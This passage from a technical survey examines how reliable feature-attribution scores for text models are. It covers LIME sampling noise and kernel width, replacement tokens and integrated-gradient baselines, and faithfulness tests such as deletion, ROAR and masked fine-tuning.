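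For text, Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each ranking with the ranking from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms (about 29 tokens long), 82% for messages of about 11 tokens and 71.5% for film reviews of about 230 tokens. When they repeated LIME on the same reviews and the same model with 4,500 samples, on average 82 or 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five.

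This kind of noise does limited harm to token selection because it mostly swaps words with similar scores. If a program masks the top 15% of tokens, those well above the cut-off are still masked, and most of the errors are near the cut-off, where the choice of token matters least.

Noise also shrinks predictably, with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many model runs. Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, works out how many samples it needs. Before it adds a feature to the explanation, it tests whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up in a new sample. If *z* is the size of the lead divided by its standard error, and $z_\alpha$ the value that the test requires, the method needs about

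$$n' = n \left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2$$

samples. At the usual 5% level $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, so a lead with *z* = 0.5 after 1,000 samples calls for about 10,800. If two features matter equally, no number is enough, so the method also needs an upper limit.

With a limit of 10,000 samples, the Jaccard index for the top five breast cancer features rose from 0.59 to 0.85. With a limit of 100,000 samples, the index rose from 0.26 to 1.0 for one sepsis patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the other. Running a model 100,000 times on a 1,000-token text would take about as much computation as training on it 33,000 times.

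### Why a narrow kernel adds noise

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found much worse instability on images, where LIME hides patches instead of words. With 16,384 samples, two runs that differed only in the random seed had a Jaccard index below 0.4. For two lists of 20 patches, an index of 0.4 means they share about 11.

They trace this to the kernel, the function that gives less weight to samples with more missing. In their set-up, a sample with *k* hidden patches has the weight

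$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. Hiding a single patch lowers the weight to $e^{-16}$, or about $10^{-7}$. If the image has 20 patches, a typical sample hides ten of them and has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Samples with at most one hidden patch are so rare that fewer than a third of runs with 16,384 samples would contain even one. The samples together then weigh almost nothing against the penalty that pulls all coefficients towards zero. The scores come out close to zero, and their order depends on which few samples happened to be closest to the original.

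Tan and colleagues solve this by building the weights into the sampling. Their method keeps each patch with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and counts all samples equally. With unlimited samples it would give the same scores as LIME, but without wasting runs on samples with no weight. They report stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples, while LIME's index was still about 0.4 with over 2,000.

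Part of this improvement may come from samples that leave the image unchanged. At a width of 0.25, the formula keeps each patch with a probability of 0.9999999. For an image with 20 patches, the chance that any of 400 samples is missing a patch is less than one in a thousand. If the experiments followed the formula, the method was nearly always fitting a line to 400 copies of the same image. Two runs would then agree even though their scores contained no information about which patches mattered. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. With 128 samples, the index fell from 0.95 at a width of 0.25 to 0.60 at 0.5 and 0.49 at 5.

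The default settings for text don't have this problem. LIME's text kernel still gives a text that has lost half its words about half the weight of the original, and hiding one word in 20 lowers the weight only to 0.995. So the differences between runs that Burger and colleagues found are probably ordinary sampling error, from estimating the scores of many words with a few thousand samples. But anyone who narrows the kernel to make LIME more local will need many more samples. Tan and colleagues found that LIME became more stable on 100 film reviews as the kernel became wider.

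### Rewording the text

A small change to the text can also change the ranking. Burger and colleagues replaced a few words with similar ones, looking for versions with the same predicted label and nearly the same meaning but a different LIME ranking. They changed at most 10% of the words, or three words in short texts, and did not change the top-ranked words.

Because they had also repeated LIME on the unchanged texts, they could compare the effect of rewording with sampling noise. This table shows how many of the top words stayed at the top, as a range over three classifiers:

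| Texts | Top words compared | Same text, new run | Random rewording | Most disruptive rewording found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, about 230 tokens | 5 | 82–83% | 78–84% | 72–75% |
| Symptom descriptions, about 29 tokens | 3 | 76–88% | 77–85% | 67–74% |
| Messages, about 11 tokens | 2 | 87–93% | 72–79% | 71–78% |

For film reviews, random rewording made little difference beyond the noise. It mattered more for the shortest texts, where three words make up about a quarter of the text and may include a top word. Deliberately chosen edits had a clear effect for all three kinds of text.

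Burger and colleagues object to a 2021 study by Sinha and colleagues that reported strong effects from rewording. They argue that the study used only 500 samples, so much of the change may have been noise, and that it allowed edits to the top-ranked words, which naturally changes the explanation.

Even effects larger than the noise aren't necessarily errors. The researchers required the predicted label to stay the same, but the model may have reached it differently, in which case a faithful score should change too. The new texts were also less natural. For film reviews, their perplexity (which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability) roughly doubled.

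In one of their examples, replacing "think" with "thinking" in a tweet moved "thinking" from fifth to first in LIME's ranking. This change has a simpler cause. The tweet already contained "thinking", so after the edit LIME's shared score for the word covered two occurrences instead of one.

In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) looked for the fewest word changes that would make two rankings differ by a set amount. In the most sensitive texts, one change was often enough. In one description of symptoms, replacing "really" with "truly" lowered the similarity between the rankings to 49%.

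The measure behind that figure gives half of its weight to whether the same word is in first place, so swapping the top two words of an otherwise identical list lowers the similarity to 50%. That swap doesn't affect a program that selects both words. The search's success rate also depends heavily on the measure. At a 50% similarity threshold, it succeeded on every symptom description under one measure and on only 4% under another. Each of these figures comes from about 20 texts.

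Gradient scores can be fragile too. According to Zhou and colleagues, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) shows how to change an input imperceptibly so that the label stays the same but the explanation is very different. This is possible because a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. If the output curves sharply, even a tiny $\delta$ can change the gradient a lot. Text can't be edited by such a tiny amount, since the smallest possible edit swaps one token for another. But training shifts the embeddings slightly at every step, so gradient scores may go out of date quickly where the curvature is high.

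### What to put in place of a hidden word

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words to explain why the replacement matters. The leave-one-out score of "tedious" is the model's output for "tedious" minus its output for a mask token. But the classifier never saw a lone mask token while learning the task, so its output for the mask depends largely on its random starting weights. If two trained copies of the classifier both give "tedious" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask 0.3 and the other gives it 0.7, then "tedious" scores 0.65 in the first copy and 0.25 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word.

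To find out how unfamiliar different replacements are, Hase and colleagues hid a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. They hid the same tokens each time and compared five options:

- deleting the token;
- putting a mask token in its place;
- setting its embedding to the zero vector;
- attention masking, which leaves the token where it is but stops the rest of the model from reading it;
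- filling the gap with words from a language model and averaging the predictions.

They tested ten trained copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two tasks. Mask tokens and attention masking lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, the zero vector was up to 10.5 percentage points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa on the same task, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking. Filling in words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

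That last result is surprising because filled-in text looks the most natural, but accuracy depends on more than how unfamiliar the text is. If a language model completes "a ____ film" with "great", the text is ordinary but contains new evidence for the wrong label. The other four replacements only remove evidence, so comparing them with each other is more informative.

The differences mostly disappeared when Hase and colleagues also trained the classifiers on texts with tokens hidden in the same way. Masked language modelling also trains a model on texts with mask tokens, but it usually hides a much smaller share of the text than LIME's samples do.

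### Words filled in by a language model

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested whether natural replacements give better scores. They examined input marginalisation, a version of leave-one-out that replaces the removed word with candidates from BERT and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by their probabilities.

The trouble is that BERT often suggests the original word. If *p* is the probability of that word and $\bar f$ the average output with the other suggestions, the score is

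$$f(x) - \big[\,p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,\bar f\,\big] = (1-p)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f\big)$$

In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. The word's score therefore can't exceed 0.021, however much the classifier depends on it. Pham and colleagues compute the scores from log-odds, which changes the numbers, but the scores still approach zero as BERT's probability for the original word approaches 1. "Hot" in "hot air balloons" scored close to zero even after the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer. BERT's first guess was the original word 49 to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset, so such cases aren't rare.

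The method also addresses a problem that is small for single words, since deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points. In tests that remove the highest-scoring words from the training data and retrain the classifier, filling in words was never significantly better than plain deletion and was significantly worse in one comparison.

LIME hides about half of the words at once, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points and left more room for improvement. When Pham and colleagues filled each gap with BERT's first guess, LIME's scores became slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, though they agreed no better with the words that people had marked as important.

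A near-zero score for "hot" correctly measures how little information the word gives the classifier beyond the rest of the text, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier doesn't use the word. Deleting a word and replacing it with BERT's suggestions are different conventions, and averaging over more suggestions won't make their scores agree.

Mihaila, Polat and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, replaced BERT with a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each text, it writes 20 versions that keep some words exactly and replace the others. In half of them it tries to preserve the predicted label, and in the other half it tries to change it. The researchers compared the scores with words that people had marked in 50 texts from each of three datasets. The measure is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5:

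| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hateful posts (HateXplain) | Ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME's score of 0.255 is suspiciously far below chance (0.5). Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, better than any method in the table. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the result to the nonsensical texts that deletion produces, but such texts would more likely push the score towards 0.5 than below it.

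LIME may instead have been explaining the wrong label. The LIME package explains label 1 by default. In the usual numbering, this is "acceptable" for CoLA and "normal" for HateXplain, whereas the test contained only unacceptable sentences and hateful or offensive posts. Explaining label 1 would therefore reverse the rankings on both datasets. On SST-2, which has a balance of positive and negative texts, it would give a result close to 0.5. This explanation fits the table well, though it is only a guess. The paper also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25.

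The comparison with integrated gradients is probably more reliable, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. LIME-LLM may also have an unfair advantage in a plausibility test. To change the label, it tends to replace words that seem important in advance, such as strong sentiment words. Claude's word choices can therefore influence the scores, and they probably resemble a person's. The choice of language model is also arbitrary. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the result on film reviews fell from 0.681 to 0.578.

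### Moving the baseline

Gradient methods also have a version of the replacement problem. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shows it with a change that doesn't affect what a model does. If a model multiplies its input by 2, then at an input of 3 the output is 6, the gradient is 2 and gradient × input is 6.

If we add 1 to every input and subtract 2 from the output to correct for it, the old input of 3 becomes 4 and the output is still $2 \times 4 - 2 = 6$. The new model gives the same answer as the old one in every case, but gradient × input is now $2 \times 4 = 8$.

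Integrated gradients have the same problem if the baseline stays at zero, but not if the baseline moves with the data:

| Score | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline fixed at 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moves from 0 to 1 | 6 | 6 |

Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this with two networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and made the same predictions, but one read pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for both networks, as did integrated gradients from a black image (the lowest pixel value in the data). Gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero gave different heatmaps for each network. When they shifted the inputs by a picture of a checkered box instead of a constant, the picture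 appeared in the heatmaps from both baselines, although it did not affect the predictions.

A language model's token embeddings can shift in the same way, as the earlier discussion of gradient × input showed. BERT adds position vectors to its token embeddings, so subtracting the same vector from every position vector would cancel the shift. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would change too, but a mask token would still work as a baseline because its embedding would shift with the others.

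Shifting the inputs can change the ranking of tokens as well as their scores. If the example had a second token with a gradient of 1 and an input of 5, gradient × input would score the two tokens 6 and 5. After subtracting 2 from every input and correcting the bias, the scores would be 2 and 3, so a program that selects the top token would pick the second token instead of the first.

### Baselines for text

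In practice nobody shifts a finished model's embeddings, and zero might still be a natural baseline if training gave it a meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that it does, because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings near zero, so a completely unimportant word would have an embedding of exactly zero. But *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in the scores from integrated gradients and suggests that the zero baseline may not suit word embeddings.

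*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three other common baselines alongside zero: the embedding of the mask token, the embedding of the padding token that fills up short texts, and the average of all the embeddings. If the embeddings were shifted, all three would shift with them. A token always scores zero if its embedding equals the baseline, so choosing a baseline also means choosing which embedding counts as uninformative.

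Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, since the scores then add up to the output for the text. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured the output for texts made up entirely of mask or padding tokens:

| Length in tokens | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
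| Only padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

For a text of 100 tokens with an output of 3, the scores would add up to 2.93 with the mask baseline and 1.88 with the padding baseline. The mask is clearly better for texts of 25 tokens or more, but neither is close to neutral for very short texts. Even a baseline with an output near zero can be a poor one. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a slightly altered picture of something else can also score zero for "elephant", and the alteration could then show up in the explanation.

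*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) also prefers the mask token, because the model has been trained to treat it as a stand-in for any word. It argues that the padding token is untrained, so its embedding may happen to be close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* suggests instead that training may have changed the padding embedding. In either case, there is no reason to expect the padding embedding to represent "no information".

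This argument works only for models trained with mask tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as its baseline for such a model, and notes that ordinary next-token models have no equivalent. These models haven't learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. Even with a suitable mask token, integrated gradients use embeddings between the two ends of the path that are part mask and part word, and the model didn't see such mixtures in training.

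Combining these choices produces many versions of one method. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists eight versions of integrated gradients that differ in three settings: a zero or mask baseline, the logit or the probability as output, and 100 or 1,000 steps.

### Telling noise from a convention

With enough samples, a score is roughly

$$\hat{s}_i = s_i(c) + \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}}\,\varepsilon$$

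where *c* stands for all the conventions, *n* is the number of samples, $\sigma_i$ is the amount of noise in one sample and $\varepsilon$ is random, with an average of zero. Increasing *n* removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged. In Mardaoui and Garreau's example, the score of "came" was negative with one kernel width and positive with another. More samples would only make each answer more certain.

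| Setting | Do more model runs remove its effect? |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Yes |
| Number of steps in integrated gradients | Yes |
| LIME's kernel width | No |
| Replacement for hidden tokens | No |
| Baseline | No |
| Logit, probability or loss as output | No |

Running the method twice with different seeds, then again with a different replacement or baseline, helps separate sampling noise from the effect of the setting. If the rankings differ no more between settings than between seeds, the experiment hasn't shown that the setting matters. Tan and colleagues compared LIME's explanations with six ways of filling hidden image patches, including black, white and red. With over 2,000 samples, the Jaccard index for the top patch stayed below 0.7. They take this as evidence that the filling matters, but at LIME's default width, changing only the seed also produced large differences, so some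 of the effect is probably noise.

When a convention such as the replacement value or baseline affects the scores, averaging over several options gives a stable number with no clear meaning. It makes more sense to choose the convention that matches how training will change the input. The scores should measure the effect of replacing tokens with mask tokens if training will mask them, or the effect of deleting tokens if training will drop them.

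## Testing whether a score is faithful

A developer can use the same replacement value as in training and still get poor scores, because the method may estimate the right quantity badly. Nobody knows the true scores for a real model, so researchers test the estimated scores indirectly. If the output depends on the high-scoring tokens, hiding them should change it more than hiding others.

Checking whether two methods agree is easier, but it is weak evidence of whether either is faithful. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, discuss earlier studies that found little correlation between attention weights (how strongly a model draws on each token) and other scores, and concluded that attention is unfaithful. This follows only if the other scores are faithful. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. For the model that needs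 only one of "great" and "liked", leave-one-out and gradient × input both give each word a score of zero.

### The deletion test

The deletion test hides the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the output falls. A companion test keeps only those tokens and hides the rest. If *K* is the set of top tokens, $x_{\setminus K}$ the text without them and $x_K$ the text with nothing else, the two measures are

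$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus K}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_K)$$

Good scores should give high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Researchers usually repeat the test for several values of *K* and average the results.

Masking tokens can lower the output either by removing information the model needs or by making the input unfamiliar, which by itself lowers accuracy, as Hase and colleagues found. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative. Masking the five highest-scoring tokens lowers this to 0.55, and masking five random tokens lowers it to 0.70. Then 0.25 of the 0.40 drop would occur even if the tokens were chosen at random.

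Subtracting the random control doesn't fully solve the problem, because a method might favour tokens whose absence makes the text especially strange, such as the marker that separates two sentences. Hiding these tokens could lower the output a lot even though they carry no information about the label.

The test also favours some methods by construction. If it hides only one token and uses the same replacement value as leave-one-out, the drop in the output is the leave-one-out score, so no other method can do better on the test.

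### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. They scored every pixel in the training and test images and replaced the highest-scoring share with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network learned from images altered in the same way, the alterations are no longer unfamiliar to it.

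The effect of retraining was very large. These are the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Images | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Original | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced at random | Retrained | 63.53% |
| 90% of pixels replaced at random | Original | 0.5% |

Without retraining, accuracy falls by about 76 percentage points. Retraining recovers 63 of them, so most of the collapse came from the unfamiliar input.

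Hooker and colleagues showed that a plain deletion test can mislead, using artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. In the plain deletion test, accuracy still fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model after removing features, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

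On ImageNet and two other image collections, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random scores, and mostly did worse, at choosing which pixels to remove before retraining the network. This was true at every share of pixels removed, from 10 to 90%. They also did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work.

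Squaring a single gradient or integrated-gradients map made it slightly better than random, so the sign was probably part of the problem. Ranking by signed value puts pixels with large negative scores at the bottom, although the network may depend on them just as much. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients, did far better. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why.

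They also tried the reverse, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. The retrained networks' accuracies fell within a narrow range, so this test hardly distinguished good scores from bad ones. If the same is true of text, keeping the "important" tokens may look successful whatever method chose them.

These experiments, from 2018, used image networks. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, which is probably why a network could learn from a random tenth of them. Words in a sentence are less interchangeable, so the failure of gradients on images doesn't establish how well they work on text.

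### Recomputing the scores after each removal

If accuracy doesn't fall in ROAR, the scores may be bad, or the data may be redundant. Madsen and colleagues (2021) give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A faithful method may put "great" first because the model relies on it. Once "great" is gone, the retrained model can use "liked" instead, and accuracy stays high.

Recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores with the retrained model and then masks the next 10%. If the retrained model relies on "liked" instead, a faithful method will now give that word a high score. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, the recursive version exactly matched the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

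To summarise the result as one number, they compare performance with random masking, $b(r)$, and performance with masking by score, $p(r)$, where $r$ is the share of tokens masked:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

RACU (relative area between curves) is 0% for a method no better than chance, and would be 100% if performance dropped immediately to its level with everything masked.

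Madsen and colleagues tested eight datasets with two architectures, RoBERTa and an older recurrent network. IMDB and SST are film reviews, and Anemia and Diabetes are hospital records. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the three bAbI sets are artificial puzzles that need one, two or three sentences of a story. The RoBERTa results, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
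|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

On text, unlike on images, nearly all the scores beat random masking. The gradient norm beat gradient × input on every dataset. Integrated gradients, which took 50 gradients per text, beat the gradient norm on three datasets and did worse on five.

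The −27.9% result on bAbI-3 means that masking by integrated gradients did less damage than masking at random. The size of this failure is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −77% to −10% and RoBERTa's accuracy on these puzzles varied a lot between runs.

The architecture mattered as much as the task. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa and −13.9% with the recurrent network. On IMDB, the gradient norm scored 25.4% with RoBERTa and 3.1% with the recurrent network. Madsen and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend any one method in general, and that developers have to test the methods on their own model and task.

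Masking 10% at a time still leaves some redundancy, because all the tokens in a batch are scored from the same text. The researchers therefore also masked one token at a time, up to ten tokens, retraining the model and recomputing the scores after each. On Diabetes, using integrated gradients, RoBERTa's performance was 65% after masking about 51 tokens in one batch, but 55% after masking only ten one at a time. On bAbI-3, using the gradient norm, it was 65% after masking 30 tokens in one batch and 30% after masking ten one at a time. A program that scores a text once and masks the top 15% in one batch may therefore mask many tokens that matter less than their scores suggest.

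### The top fifth of the ranking

In most of these experiments, performance fell most when the first 10 or 20% of tokens were removed. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods are best at finding the most important tokens and that the rest of the ranking is noisy.

If only the top of the ranking is informative, the score would be useful for masking a small share of each text but not for dropping the bottom half. The flat part of the curve is only weak evidence that the lower rankings are noise, though. If a puzzle depends on a handful of words, performance will fall steeply when they are removed and then level off because there is little left to lose, even if the method ranked all the remaining tokens perfectly. The steep part does show that the first tokens removed carried information.

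### Label leakage

In some runs, performance rose as more tokens were masked, although removing information can't normally help a model. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to computing the scores for the correct label's output. The choice of masked tokens then depends on the label, so the retrained model can learn to infer the label from the mask.

Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and the word "and" appears in 60 positive and 40 negative ones. A model that uses only this word gets 120 of the 200 right, or 60%. Now suppose the scores mark "and" as important for the positive label but not for the negative one, so the program masks it only in positive reviews. Every review that still contains "and" is now negative. A model that labels those 40 reviews negative and all others positive gets 140 right, or 70%, even though the program only removed words.

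Leakage is a fairly mild problem for a faithfulness test. According to Madsen and colleagues, it can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. The recursive version can also correct some of the leakage, since "and" should now score high for the negative label and be removed in the next round.

Leakage could do more harm in ordinary training. Masking training texts by scores for the true label makes the pattern of masked tokens depend on the label, and the model may learn that pattern instead of the task. The pattern is missing when people use the model, because they don't know the label in advance. Using scores for the model's predicted label instead probably helps little, because a good model nearly always predicts the true label on training data.

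### What retraining tests measure

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the altered data. Removing the highest-scored features can eliminate much of that information even if the scores don't reflect what the model relied on.

Their proof uses two coin flips, with the first coin as the label. Suppose that half the models rely on the first coin and half on the second, and that a perfect method always marks the coin each model relies on. Masking the marked coin leaves the label readable for half the models. Fixed scores that mark the first coin for every model carry no information about the models, but they get a better ROAR result because masking the first coin always removes the label. The example is contrived, because a model that relied on the second coin would only be guessing the label.

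Their experiments on images are more worrying. Blurring the score maps before masking improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring doesn't use the network and so can't add information about it. Another simple filter, which gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood, improved the result in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant of ROAR that reduces leakage through the shape of the mask.

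The likely reason is that solid patches hide more than scattered dots. Song and colleagues compared random pixels with one random rectangle of the same total area on photographs of birds. Neither choice uses the network:

| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A random rectangle would look like an excellent method if compared with random pixels. The smoothness of the masks alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. Song and colleagues did not test text, but a method that marks whole phrases in text might have a similar advantage over one that marks scattered words, since a model can often guess a single missing word from its neighbours. If so, a fair control would hide random phrases of the same lengths.

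This objection matters less for choosing training tokens than for explaining a model. ROAR trains one model on data with selected tokens removed and compares it with another trained on data with random tokens removed, which is close to the experiment a developer would run anyway. If the developer wants to know what a model can still learn from the altered data, the remaining information about the label is the right thing to measure, whether or not the scores describe the original model.

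### Training the model to read masked text

Three years after Recursive ROAR, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) raised three objections of their own to retraining in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*: it takes a lot of computation, it leaks the label, and it tests a different model from the one that produced the scores. They proposed training a single model to handle masked text and then running the plain deletion test on it.

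Masked fine-tuning changes only how a masked language model is adapted to the task. Half of each batch stays intact. For each example in the other half, the program draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. Varying the rate prepares the model for every stage of a deletion test. Hase and colleagues had a similar idea but masked a fixed number of tokens.

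On 16 datasets, masked fine-tuning did not lower RoBERTa's accuracy on unmasked text. It took up to about twice as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two of the bAbI puzzles. With every token masked, an ordinary fine-tuned model did worse than always guessing the most common label. After masked fine-tuning, the model did about as well as that guess, which is nearly the best possible without any words. In a statistical test of the model's internal values, masked texts consistently resembled the model's usual inputs only after masked fine-tuning, and even then a few datasets were exceptions at 100% masking.

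The deletion test then works as in Recursive ROAR, with new scores after every 10% but without retraining. These are the RACU values for the smaller RoBERTa on SST-2 (film reviews) and bAbI-2:

| Method | SST-2, signed | SST-2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | – | 40.4 | – | 96.3 |
| Gradient × input | −12.2 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 92.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 105.6 | 45.3 | 136.3 | 98.3 |
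| Leave-one-out | 171.3 | 54.9 | 136.0 | 96.3 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Values can exceed 100% because masking by signed scores can do more damage than masking everything. If a program masks only the words that support the right label, the remaining words push the model towards the wrong one.

For leave-one-out on SST-2, keeping the sign mattered much more than switching methods. For gradient × input, keeping the sign made the results worse, and masking by the signed scores on SST-2 did less damage than random masking. This fits the Learning Interpretability Tool's warning about the signs of gradient × input scores. A program that drops tokens because they hurt a prediction relies on that sign.

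Leave-one-out had an advantage because it masks tokens with the same symbol as the test. Beam search had a larger one because it tries many masking orders and keeps those that do the most damage, which directly optimises the test result. Madsen and colleagues (2024) expected both to do well for these reasons. The advantage is legitimate if training will mask tokens in the same way, because the test then measures what the developer wants to know. It would be misleading if training deleted tokens instead.

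The approach depends on a model already trained with a mask symbol. Madsen and colleagues suggest that next-token models could learn to use one too, but they left this to later work.

### Tests with a known answer

Another way to test scores is to build the right answer into the data. Suppose a tester adds the made-up word "zorp" to a random half of a set of reviews and relabels that half as positive. A model trained on this data will probably learn that "zorp" means positive. The tester can check this by adding the word to negative reviews and seeing whether the predictions flip. If they do, a faithful method should give "zorp" a high score, and the tester can count how often it does.

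In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues planted false clues of this kind in real datasets and, as Madsen and colleagues (2021) report, also concluded that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. Madsen and colleagues consider this the soundest of the earlier tests, but point out that a model may behave differently on texts with a planted clue, so a score that passes the test may still be unfaithful on ordinary texts. A single decisive word is also easy to identify, because nothing else in the text gives the same information.

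The test is more relevant to removing misleading tokens than to masking informative words in clean text, because misleading tokens, like the email headers that LIME found in the newsgroup posts, are the kind of clue the test uses.

Pramanik and colleagues built a looser version of this test for their method, HETA. They joined a passage from a story to a passage from a science text, added a question about the science, and checked whether the scores fell on the science passage. A word counted as supporting the answer only if two OpenAI models both marked it.

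This set-up assumes that the model gets its answer from the passage. In the example, the question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. A large language model can answer this without the passage, so a faithful method might correctly give the passage a low score. Replacing the fact with an invented one would be a better test, since the model could then get the answer only from the text.

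In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) test whether the scores depend on what the model learned. They replace a trained model's parameters with random numbers, or train it on shuffled labels, and compute the scores again. Scores that reflect what the model learned should then change. If they hardly change, they must come mainly from something else, such as the input itself. An edge detector fails this check because it gives the same map for every network.

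Passing the check is weak evidence, however. Scores drawn at random change completely each time, so they pass easily.

### Comparisons on current language models

Most deletion tests on current next-token models still use inputs unlike those the models saw in training. These models have no mask symbol, and retraining them for each test takes too much compute, so researchers usually replace the embeddings of hidden tokens with zero vectors.

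One popular version hides tokens at random according to their scores. Zhao and Shan, who proposed it for language models, keep each token with a probability equal to its score, which has to lie between 0 and 1. Write $D$ for the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and $D_0$ for the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

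where $D_{\text{keep}}$ comes from keeping tokens with probability $s_i$ and $D_{\text{remove}}$ from removing them with that probability. They are soft forms of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a simple flaw. A method with higher scores on average keeps more of the text and so does better on Soft-NS. Here are some of their results for film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

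| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM (their own) | 62 | 0.138 |

Value Zeroing is a perturbation method that blanks out what a token passes on inside the model. Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, simply because they kept at least four times as many words.

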